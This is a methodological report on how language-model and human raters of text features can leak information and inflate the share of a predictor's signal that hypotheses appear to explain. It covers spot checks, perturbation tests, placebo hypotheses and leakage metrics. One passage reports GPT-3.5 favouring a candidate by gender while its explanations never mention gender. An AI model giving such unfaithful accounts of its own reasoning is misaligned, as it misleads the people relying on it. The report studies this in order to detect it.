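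How appealing someone looks is partly a matter of taste, and a labeller has less freedom with "mentions being surprised". But the halo effect can also reach questions with a factual answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to look for errors in text written by language models. Hidden instructions had made the models write some of the texts cautiously and others assertively. The researchers also labelled 300 texts carefully themselves, to estimate the real error rates. Leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

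| Style of the text | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Workers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each type of error separately, but the tone of the text still seems to have affected their answers.

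Suppose someone trained a predictor of which texts readers prefer and explained it with the hypothesis "contains a factual error". Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores in this study, so the workers' error labels would help predict preferences partly because they reflect tone. Those labels would leak, and a language model with the same bias toward assertive text would give the same labels.

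Hosking and colleagues say that their own labels are not strictly unbiased either. If the 300 texts were spread evenly over the experiment's five styles, each of the researchers' figures rests on about 60 texts, which is too few to be confident that assertive texts contained more errors than cautious ones. The evidence that workers overlooked far more errors in assertive texts is stronger.

In an earlier part of the study, the researchers found something closer to a classic halo effect. They sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different question from the one on the screen. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the question. The workers weren't careless, since they rated these texts lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time. They also agreed with one another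 fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale.

### When people and the model share a leak

A spot check doesn't reveal a leak that the human annotators share with the model. In the earlier example, the model wrongly labeled 16% of high-scoring headlines and 6% of low-scoring ones "present". Suppose these are the rates among headlines that truly don't mention surprise. Suppose also that teasing headlines lead people to wrongly answer "present" for 10% of the high-scoring ones and 2% of the low-scoring ones, and that the model gets all of these wrong too.

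The check counts those headlines as correct ratings. Among the headlines that people still mark "absent", the model's apparent false-positive rates are 6.7% and 4.1%. With 150 headlines per group, the difference between these rates gives a *z* of about 1, so the model passes the check even though its real gap is ten points.

Recruiting more labellers of the same kind doesn't solve this. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which studies how well people and models judge the views of social groups, derives the error that remains as the number of human annotators grows without limit. That error stays above zero because people share biases. For example, *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a study of students' photographs in which people expected the students they found attractive to do well academically, although attractiveness was not correlated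 with actual academic performance.

Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained labellers. For a feature that should be visible in the text, the researcher can also require labellers to mark the words that satisfy the definition. A labeller who wants to answer "present" for "What this dog dug up will change your weekend" would then have to find words that mention surprise, and there aren't any. Marking such words is harder for "is intriguing", which is one reason to be more suspicious of high agreement on vague hypotheses.

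### Labels made with the model's help

A researcher can also create shared mistakes by showing people the model's ratings and asking them to correct any that are wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that this changes the labels considerably. They took 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about vaccines and COVID-19 and had five online workers label each one with any of 20 themes. Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

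The workers' majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on the format. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a list, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases.

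Agreement among the workers also rose. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Part of this agreement came from the workers having seen the same answers, so it is weaker evidence of a clear definition than high agreement normally is.

The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest themes when workers labeled without help, with 4 quotes, but it had 19 when they saw the list. The procedure didn't save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with it, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions.

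Unaided workers are not a perfect standard for such open-ended themes, so the shift doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might be less easily influenced. But the labels are no longer independent of the ratings they are supposed to test, which is a problem for a spot check.

In the study, the majority left out 60% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 13% to 19% with them, a fall of at least two-thirds. If people in the headline check also accepted two-thirds of the model's false positives, the check would find only 8 of the 24 on high-scoring headlines and 3 of the 9 on low-scoring ones. The value of *z* would drop from 2.8 to about 1.7, which is no longer significant. People should therefore record their labels on a blank form before they see any of the model's answers.

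### When people disagree with one another

Even random mistakes by labellers can make a perfect rater appear to leak. Suppose surprise does attract clicks, so that 30% of high-scoring headlines mention it but only 10% of low-scoring ones do. The model labels every headline correctly, while a single human labeller misses a fifth of the mentions at random. Out of 100 high-scoring headlines, the labeller marks 76 as "absent", but 6 of those do mention surprise, and the model correctly marks them "present". Out of 100 low-scoring headlines, the same happens with 2 of the 92 that the labeller marks "absent". The model's apparent false-positive rates are 7.9% and 2.2%, and with 150 "absent" headlines per group, *z* would be about 2.3.

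Having three people label each headline and taking the majority reduces this problem. If each of them independently overlooks 20% of cases, the majority overlooks about 10%, and the false gap shrinks from 5.7 to 3.1 percentage points. The researcher should settle the voting rule in advance, because it can change the result a lot. In Schroeder and colleagues' unaided labels, the share of GPT-4's themes that people confirmed fell from 40% to 24% when the rule required four votes out of five instead of three.

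Dropping the headlines on which people disagree can hide a leak, because a cue such as a teasing tone has the most influence on borderline cases. Suppose a check covers 150 "absent" headlines with high scores and 150 with low scores, and people are split on 40 in each group. The model labels 18 of the split headlines "present" in the high-score group and 5 in the low-score group. Among the 110 unanimous headlines in each group, it mislabels only 6 with high scores and 4 with low scores, so dropping the split headlines removes nearly all evidence of the leak.

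A better approach is to send contested headlines to an adjudicator who knows the rubric well and cannot see the predictor's scores or who gave which answer. The adjudicator should also judge the headlines on which the labellers and the model disagree, mixed with a random sample of those on which they agree. If the adjudicator reviews only the disagreements, every correction makes the labels agree more with the model.

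If people often disagree about what the definition covers, the researcher has to rewrite it. Reading individual disagreements can show what is unclear, as in a worked example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). A language model rated how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2. It differed from the experts on seven of ten conversations, scoring one point too high each time. In one case its explanation described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it was counting two qualities that the researchers wanted to keep separate. The example data also include the students' course grades. If students with measurable goals get better grades, an analysis using these ratings would wrongly attribute some of that relationship to specificity.

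After revisions to the prompt, agreement in the example rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The guide recommends using one set of labelled texts to improve the prompt and a separate set to report the final result. Likewise, a researcher who revises the prompt or switches models until the gap in false-positive rates disappears needs freshly labelled headlines to find out whether the leak has gone. Changing the model calls for a new check because different models generally make different errors (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026).

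## What do perturbation tests and placebo hypotheses show?

A spot check can show that a rater makes more mistakes on high-scoring headlines, but it doesn't identify the cue that causes them, and it misses any leak that the human labellers share. In a perturbation test, the researcher edits a headline, has the rater judge it again and checks whether the rating changed. The researcher doesn't need to know the right rating, only whether the edit should have changed it.

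The rating should stay the same when the researcher changes something the hypothesis doesn't mention, and it should move when the researcher changes only the named feature. Both tests are necessary. For example, a rater who is asked whether each headline is surprising and always answers "no" will pass the first test but fail the second.

### Testing one cue, step by step

Suppose the editor has read the false positives from a spot check and suspects that the rater mistakes teasing for a mention of surprise. Teasing is a suitable cue to test because the definition of "mentions being surprised" doesn't cover it and because it is probably more common in high-scoring headlines. A cue that is equally common at all scores can't give the rater any information about the predictor's score.

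Next, the editor adds a tease to some headlines that neither tease nor mention surprise. "Council approves budget for new bus lanes" could become "Council approves budget for new bus lanes, and here's what it means for your street". In the opposite test, the editor removes only the mention of surprise, so "Village stunned as river turns pink overnight" becomes "Village's river turns pink overnight" and the right answer is now "no". A rater who still says "yes" is probably reacting to the strange event, which may also be what attracts readers.

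People who don't know the purpose of the study then check the edits. They see the versions separately, apply the written definition to each, and say whether the headline teases. Before looking at the rater's answers, the researcher drops any pair in which the edit failed or changed the true value. The researcher would probably have to drop the pair containing "You won't believe what the council approved", because that headline arguably mentions surprise.

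The rater judges each version in a separate request, with the prompt from the original study and no sign of which version was edited. If the raters are people, different people should see the two versions. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the researcher needs several ratings of each version, or at least a second rating of some unedited headlines to see how often ratings change without an edit. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) samples several responses to each version for this reason.

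Finally, the researcher averages the changes. If the answer goes from "no" to "yes" in 44 of 200 pairs and from "yes" to "no" in 4, teasing shifts the rating by 40/200, or 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

Asking a language model what influenced its answer is not a substitute for a perturbation test, because the model may leave out an input that mattered. Matton and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose the better-qualified of two nursing candidates 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

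### From a shift to the explained share

A rating that responds to teasing inflates the explained share only to the extent that teasing is related to the prediction. For yes/no ratings, the false gap between high- and low-scoring headlines is

$$\text{false gap} = \text{shift} \times (q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}})$$

where *q* is the proportion of headlines that tease, among those that don't mention surprise. If 45% of the high-scoring ones tease and 15% of the low-scoring ones do, a shift of 20 points produces a false gap of 6 points. The spot check in the last section found a gap of 10 points, so teasing would account for 6 of them and the editor would have to look for other cues behind the remaining 4. The calculation assumes that real teases affect the rater as much as the ones the editor wrote.

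Suppose 20% of headlines in both groups mention surprise and the rater labels all of those correctly. The false gap across all headlines is then 4.8 points. With the predictor's high/low call as the target, the rating has an AUC of 0.524 and explains 4.8% of the signal, although the hypothesis explains none. Gaps like this add up over a list of hypotheses, as in the example with twenty, but they add up less if one cue causes them all.

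For soft ratings, the same test estimates λ in the linear example. If ρ is the correlation between the cue and *u*, the rest of the predictor's signal, and the cue is unrelated to the true value, the explained share without random error is

$$R^2 = \frac{(a + \lambda\rho b)^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

With λ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the share rises from 25% to 33%. With the same λ and a cue unrelated to the prediction, it falls to 24%. Readers therefore need to know how strongly the cue is related to the prediction, as well as the size of the shift.

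The formula for the false gap can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the gap after a pass. If 10 of 200 pairs change in each direction, the estimated shift is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.4 points. Since teasing differs by 30 points between the groups, the false gap it causes is probably no more than 1.3 points. This limit applies only to teasing.

### When a rewrite changes more than the cue

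The rewritten bus-lane headline is also longer than the original and addresses the reader, so if its rating changes, teasing may not be the reason. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes between changing one feature of a text while everything else stays fixed and changing the text's label, which may alter other attributes too.

The most careful edits come from people. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid online workers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. A worker might have to make the food bad instead of good, or remove any sign of what it was like. With the originals, this made 15,089 texts. Five other workers then labelled every text on all four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the aspect edits, the majority label matched the edit's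 goal.

That figure shows that the edits worked, but they may also have changed tone, length and style. On a scale where 0 means an identical text, the edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so many workers had to rewrite much of the text. Abraham and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing pairs whose labels differ on only one aspect.

They used the pairs to study predictors of the star rating, including BERT, a small language model they had trained on the reviews. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the model well aligned with people, though on these numbers it gives service about 45% more weight than people do.

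They also compared published methods for estimating such effects without edited texts. Most did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. So matching real texts is a reasonable fallback when nobody can write a convincing edit, although matched texts can differ in many ways that the labels don't record.

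CEBaB tests predictors and explanation methods, but it would also work well for testing raters of hypotheses. A rater judging whether a review "praises the food" should give the same answer before and after an edit to what the review says about the service. The workers' labels could show whether people do this.

### Rewriting twice

Language models can produce edits much more cheaply, but they also make corrections they weren't asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers for quality. They told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, but it also corrected spelling mistakes. One film review with deliberately scrambled spelling scored −7.6. A rewrite meant only to replace its opening vowel with a consonant scored −5.6. A researcher who compared the two scores would conclude that the reward model gives lower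 scores to texts that open with a vowel, even though the rewrite had also corrected the spelling.

Their solution is to have the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling. Its score was still −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference.

The same correction works for ratings. Suppose a rater gives the original bus-lane headline a probability of 0.10, the teasing rewrite 0.22, and a second rewrite without the tease 0.16. Comparing the teasing rewrite with the original gives a shift of 0.12. Comparing it with the other rewrite gives 0.06, so half of the apparent shift came from the rewriting.

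Reber and colleagues tested this by adding spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. The more mistakes they added, the more negative the estimated effect of starting with a vowel became under both the simple comparison of groups and the single rewrite. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero, which is almost certainly correct. On leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than the simple comparison, and the researchers suggest that these models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mostly an artefact. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

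The proof that the method works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Headlines can violate the first assumption, because adding a tease usually lengthens a headline and removing it shortens it, so the difference in length doesn't cancel. Yes/no ratings violate the second, because a small change in polish matters only for headlines close to the line between "yes" and "no". The correction is therefore safer for soft ratings than for yes/no ratings.

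Rewriting twice also doesn't make an edit sound natural. A rater may react to an awkward sentence rather than to the cue, and the resulting shift looks like a leak but wouldn't occur with real headlines. An awkward tease may also be so obvious that the rater discounts it, so the test misses a leak that subtler teases cause. The people who confirm the edits can flag the versions they think were altered, and the researcher can check whether the shift is the same without those versions.

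### Steering text from inside a model

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate text variations by intervening in a language model while it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally tracking one concept. They turn one feature up by varying amounts, then measure how strongly that feature is present in the finished text.

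They acknowledge that steering is rarely "surgical", so texts with more of the feature may also differ in topic or tone. Controlling for an embedding of the text would not solve this, because a good embedding also records the feature itself. In their data, embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak, which leaves almost no texts with similar embeddings and different levels of the feature to compare.

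Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the embedding that the feature predicts and control for the remainder. They tested this on simulated outcomes for texts they had generated from council comments, political advertisements and Reddit comments. Controlling for the adjusted embeddings gave a substantially smaller error in the estimated effect than controlling for the full ones.

However, the subtraction also removes other differences that accompany the feature. If teasing headlines are three words longer on average, the adjusted embedding no longer contains that average difference, so controlling for the embedding can't correct for length. The researchers deal with this through an assumption, and prove that the bias is at most 2*L*δ, where δ limits how much texts with and without the feature still differ in other ways after the adjustment, and *L* is how strongly the outcome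 responds to such differences. An edit that leaves δ large can still produce a biased estimate. The simulations also favour the method, because the researchers built the simulated outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, so apart from the feature, those outcomes could not depend on anything the subtraction had removed.

### Why faces are easier than text

With images, a researcher can run a more powerful test than editing a cue by changing the image in the direction that raises a model's prediction. Dell and Rambachan explain how Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with mug shots and predicted detention. Changing the pixels directly produces something that isn't a face, so they trained a generative model on mug shots and made the changes in its internal space, where each point corresponds to a realistic face. As a check, they did the same with a predictor of age, and the faces grew older.

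They could also morph faces to change predicted detention in a direction unrelated to how well groomed the person looks, which led them to their second hypothesis, that heavy-faced defendants are detained less often. The same pairs of faces would make a strong test of leakage. If raters judge a face to be better groomed when only the rest of the predictor's signal has changed, their ratings leak. Whoever designs the test wouldn't need to name any cue, because the morph follows everything the predictor uses. But the "well groomed" direction may itself come from a model trained on people's ratings. It would then contain the leak in those ratings, and the test would partly hide it.

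Dell and Rambachan give several reasons why text has no good equivalent so far. A direction in an embedding usually mixes several concepts, and adjusting the features of a sparse autoencoder doesn't change text cleanly. To have a language model rewrite the text, the researcher must describe what to change, which is what the researcher is trying to discover. Feldman and colleagues steer text along a chosen feature, not along a trained predictor of the outcome. Tests on headlines are therefore mostly limited to cues that somebody has thought of.

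### Keeping the text and changing the hypothesis

A researcher can also keep the headlines the same and change what the rater has to look for. One version pairs a familiar name with the wrong definition. If the prompt defines "surprise" as "contains a number", a rater who follows the definition should say "yes" to "Council approves 12 new bus lanes" and "no" to the headline about the village and its pink river.

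Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this with three collections of political texts that experts had sorted into categories. They attached every definition to a different category name and recorded which one Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed:

| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition | Kept the original name | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
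| US protest reports | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Picking categories at random would match the new definition about 12.5%, 8% and 2% of the time, so the model hardly followed the definitions. Training Mistral-7B and another small model on human-labelled examples made both more accurate on the ordinary task. It also made them keep the original names more often on all three collections, by 5 to 29 points. They followed the definitions reliably more often in only one of the six combinations of model and collection.

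A model that passes simpler checks may still fail this one. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes tests that need no human labels, such as showing a model a definition from its instructions and asking for the matching category. Several small models, including a version of Mistral-7B, did well on these tests, so finding a definition is evidently easier than applying it.

Swapping definitions is an extreme test, because a sensible reader might assume the names were mixed up. A milder test replaces "surprise" with a neutral name such as "Feature 1" and keeps the definition. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tried both on models that classify political events. They warn that their results don't isolate the effect of familiar names, because parts of the prompts still contained the original names. Their cleanest finding is that listing the same categories and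 definitions in reverse order changed 21.2% of the answers on 312 examples. A prompt with only one hypothesis avoids this order effect.

Failing these tests shows that a rater isn't applying the definition, so other signals can affect the ratings. It doesn't show that those signals are related to clicks, and neither study checked whether they are related to any outcome.

Paraphrasing a hypothesis is a milder check on the ratings. "Mentions being surprised" and "says that someone was surprised" should get the same ratings and explain the same share. If people apply both wordings identically but the share explained by the model's ratings is 8% for one and 20% for the other, at least one set of the model's ratings is wrong. Agreement between paraphrases is less informative, because a rater who mistakes teasing for surprise will probably do so with either wording.

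### Placebo hypotheses

A placebo hypothesis has no relationship with the outcome, so correct ratings of it can't predict the outcome. If the actual ratings predict it, the rater's mistakes must be responsible.

Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning when they use negative controls, for which Lipsitch and colleagues set out a framework in 2010. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. The vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

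A negative control is useful only if it is subject to the same bias as the relationship of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to specify the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. This rules out placebo hypotheses that are too easy to rate. A rater's general impression of an input cannot influence the answer to "begins with a vowel", so accurate ratings of it are weak evidence of how the same rater handles "is intriguing".

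In epidemiology, a negative control only needs to have no causal link to the outcome. It may still be correlated with the outcome, and that correlation reveals the bias. A placebo for leakage must describe a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome, because an explained share counts every correlation, including those that don't come from leakage. "Mentions an animal" would be a poor choice because animal stories may be popular, in which case even a perfect rater's answers would predict clicks. Almost any natural feature of a headline has this problem to some degree.

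Inserting a placebo feature at random ensures that it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the placebo is "expresses doubt about the story". An editor takes 2,000 headlines that express no doubt, half of them clicked and half not, and adds a phrase such as "apparently" or "it seems" to a random half of each group. The clicks were recorded on the original headlines, so the added phrase can't have affected them. The correct answer to whether a headline expresses doubt is then "yes" for exactly 50% of each group.

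Suppose the rater gives these answers:

| Original headline | "Yes" with the phrase | "Yes" without it | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 480 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 54% |
| Not clicked | 460 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 48% |

The rater is right 93% of the time, but the ratings have an AUC of 0.53 for clicks. If the predictor's AUC is 0.70, this meaningless hypothesis explains 15% of the signal. The ratings' AUC is more than five standard errors above 0.50, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. When the target is the prediction, the editor should likewise use the predictor's score for the original headline, because the added phrase could change the score.

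The argument for this design is based on how randomisation works, and its numbers are invented, not experimental results. The vowel test by Reber and colleagues is similar in that it also uses a feature that shouldn't matter, but it checks an estimation method, not a rater.

A failed placebo shows that the rater can leak on this outcome. It doesn't show how much the rater leaks on a real hypothesis, so the 15% shouldn't be subtracted from other results. A pass is weaker evidence. *Negative controls* warns that opposing biases can cancel out, and the rater may also find the placebo clearer than the real hypotheses. Using several placebos that require different amounts of judgment helps.

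### Why shuffling the outcomes is not enough

A seemingly simpler test keeps the ratings and shuffles the clicks among the headlines. Researchers have long used similar tests to study the inside of neural networks. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal activity. The probe may succeed because the network encodes the property or because the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore gave each word a random label and trained the probe on those labels too. The probe should be able to learn random labels only by memorising them, so they defined selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

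Later work found problems with the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving a word like "love" one fixed label, although it can be a noun or a verb, reduces the control to simple memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on the random labels, which would have made it the least selective, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. It shuffles the real labels only among cases at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe can't benefit just from recognising the position.

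Shuffling the outcomes is a suitable control for a component that learns from labels. A rater doesn't learn from the clicks, so even a leaky rater passes, because shuffling makes the clicks unrelated to the headlines. Shuffled outcomes can show that a regression on many ratings has overfitted. To find leakage, the researcher has to keep each outcome with its headline and randomise the feature instead.

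### Finding cues that nobody thought of

Random insertion also works with the real hypothesis, and it can then detect leakage from cues that nobody has identified. To test "mentions slow service" on restaurant reviews, for example, the researcher collects 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable reviews that don't mention slow service, and adds to each a sentence drawn at random from a pool, such as "We waited forty minutes for the bill". The right answer is now "yes" for all of them. If the rater finds the sentence in 97% of the unfavourable reviews but only 88% of the favourable ones, its mistakes depend on the rest of the review, whether through tone, length or something else.

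The pool can also contain near misses, such as "The place was packed", for which the right answer stays "no". If these produce more false positives in unfavourable reviews than in favourable ones, that is also a leak. Once researchers know there is a leak, they can edit individual cues to help find its source.

But the inserted sentence may fit one group better than the other. A complaint about waiting sounds natural in an angry review but odd in a glowing one, where readers might take it as a joke. People should therefore label a sample of the altered reviews to check that the sentence means the same thing in both groups. The method also works only for features that can be inserted as a sentence or phrase. A headline can't be made intriguing, for example, without rewriting it.

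## Can reference labels measure the leak and correct the share?

A spot check compares the rater's mistakes in two groups of headlines. A researcher can also use the same labels to estimate how well the hypotheses predict the outcome when careful people rate them, and compare that with how well the model's ratings predict it. The labels have to cover a random sample of headlines, or one with known selection probabilities.

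### Ratings that predict too well

The simplest measure comes from research on concept bottleneck models. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define leakage as surplus accuracy, which is a model's accuracy with its own predicted concepts minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. In the digit experiment, where the true concepts allowed only guessing, the surplus was 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points.

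A surplus is strong evidence of leakage if the labels are right and the comparison uses the best possible predictor. With five yes/no hypotheses, there are 32 combinations of answers, so a lookup table can be the best predictor. With 20 hypotheses, there are over a million combinations, so the researcher has to fit a regression to the labels instead. The ratings might then predict better than the regression only because the regression doesn't capture how the hypotheses combine.

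The lack of a surplus is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because random error can cancel a leak, as it did in the linear example.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, propose a score called LEAK that looks for surpluses in parts of the list. They sort the *k* concepts by how strongly their reference labels correlate with the outcome, starting with the weakest. They then train one linear classifier on the reference labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values of the same concepts, and record the difference in F1:

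$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{reference}}(\ell)$$

They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to *k*, count negative gaps as zero and average the results. They then divide by one minus the average F1 from the reference labels, so that the highest possible score is 1. The idea is that weakly correlated concepts should predict badly, so if their predicted values do much better, the extra signal must come from somewhere else.

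Suppose the news site does this with three hypotheses:

| Hypotheses used | F1 from labels | F1 from ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| The weakest two | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.64 | −0.01 (counts as 0) |

The average gap is 0.063 and the average F1 from labels is 0.567, so LEAK is 0.063 / (1 − 0.567), or about 0.15. But with all three hypotheses, the ratings predict no better than the labels. A likely reason is that the ratings of the first two hypotheses contain information about the third. Leakage of this kind makes the share attributed to each hypothesis wrong but doesn't inflate the total. To check a total share, a researcher should therefore look at the gap with all hypotheses included as well as the average gap.

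Debole and colleagues calculated LEAK for concepts that came from people and from several models that process images and text. They used computer-generated shapes (is there a red pill in the picture?), photographs of celebrities (is this person male or female?) and photographs of 200 species of bird:

| Source of the concept values | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on reference labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
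| Similarity scores from CLIP, used directly | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Network trained on CLIP's scores | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Network trained on Grounding DINO's labels | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Network trained on LLaVA's yes/no answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

CLIP's similarity scores are the row closest to an ordinary rating, because they feed the final prediction without passing through another network. They leaked heavily on the shapes. On the faces, they leaked about as much as the network trained on reference labels. The other machine-labelled rows combine any leak in the labels with whatever the network picked up while learning from them. The network trained on reference labels also leaked, so its graded outputs must account for some of the measured leakage.

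On the faces, every method still had a positive gap with all 39 concepts on the list. The concept values therefore contained information about gender that the full list of reference labels did not, which would inflate a total share. The low scores for birds don't reliably show that little leaked, because several of these models had very inaccurate concepts, and errors that lower the F1 push the gaps below zero, where LEAK ignores them.

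The score of 0.99 implies that nearly every subset of concepts predicted gender almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's F1 of 0.95 when it used all the concepts. The classifier used for the score may have been better than the model's final layer, but the exact figure may still be unreliable.

### Measuring the leak as information

Two other measures use mutual information instead of accuracy. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define concepts-task leakage (CTL) as the extra information that a concept's predicted value carries about the outcome, compared with its true value. In the notation used here, for one hypothesis,

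$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(R;Y) - I(T;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where *H(Y)* is the entropy of the outcome, the total uncertainty there is to remove. Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same comparison to pairs of hypotheses. It is positive if two ratings reveal more about each other than the two true values do, as a halo effect would cause. Both scores are averages over the list.

Small CTL values can matter. The rater in the earlier yes/no example has a CTL of only 0.029, yet 20 such ratings seemed to explain 80% of the signal.

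Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, report values on this scale. They built an artificial task of sorting pictures of robots into two types, with known concepts such as the shape of the head. They left some foot shapes off the list of concepts and trained four kinds of concept model:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
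| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run with concepts the researchers labelled correctly, so they don't show how much a language model's ratings leak. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the type of robot from the picture, not from its concepts. A low CTL therefore doesn't mean that a prediction relies on the concepts.

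Parisini and colleagues hold that a concept model can't leak if it learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds them to yes or no. In their experiments, both scores for such models were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is encouraging for hard ratings, but they tested only networks trained on those datasets. The rater in the yes/no example also gives hard answers, yet its CTL is positive.

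CTL measures a net change, so random error can cancel a leak here too. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the rating adds for someone who already has the true value:

$$I(Y;R \mid T) = H(Y \mid T) - H(Y \mid R, T)$$

This is the condition for leakage from earlier in the report, with the outcome as the target. A researcher can estimate the leakage by training one classifier to predict clicks from the labels and another to predict them from the labels and ratings. The estimate is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is than the first's. Log loss penalizes a classifier for giving a low probability to what actually happened.

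In the linear example with a leak of 0.5 and enough noise to cancel it, the rating and the true value carry equal information about the prediction, so CTL is zero. But the rating still explains about 10% of the variance in the prediction that the true value leaves unexplained, which Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect. For the yes/no rater, their measure gives 0.108 bits, nearly four times the CTL, because it includes what the rater's mistakes reveal about the prediction when the true value is known. A regression on ratings alone can't use that information, so their measure is better for detecting a leak than for judging how much the leak inflates the share.

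Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data with 500 to 10,000 cases. The estimates generally fell when the researchers put less leakage into the data, but the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the true quantity cannot be negative. With 20 hypotheses, the second classifier has 40 inputs, so a few hundred labelled headlines would probably give a very noisy estimate.

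None of these measures detects label paraphrase. The true values of "mention of athlete or sports team" predict sports news almost perfectly, so accurate ratings of it have no surplus.

### Replacing the ratings with the right answers

A researcher can also fit a regression on the ratings, then apply its weights to the reference labels. If the ratings leaked, predictions often get worse even though the inputs are now correct. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified the concepts in a set of generated images with an accuracy of 1.000. When given the true concepts, one model did as well as a classifier trained on them, while the other's accuracy was 67 points lower.

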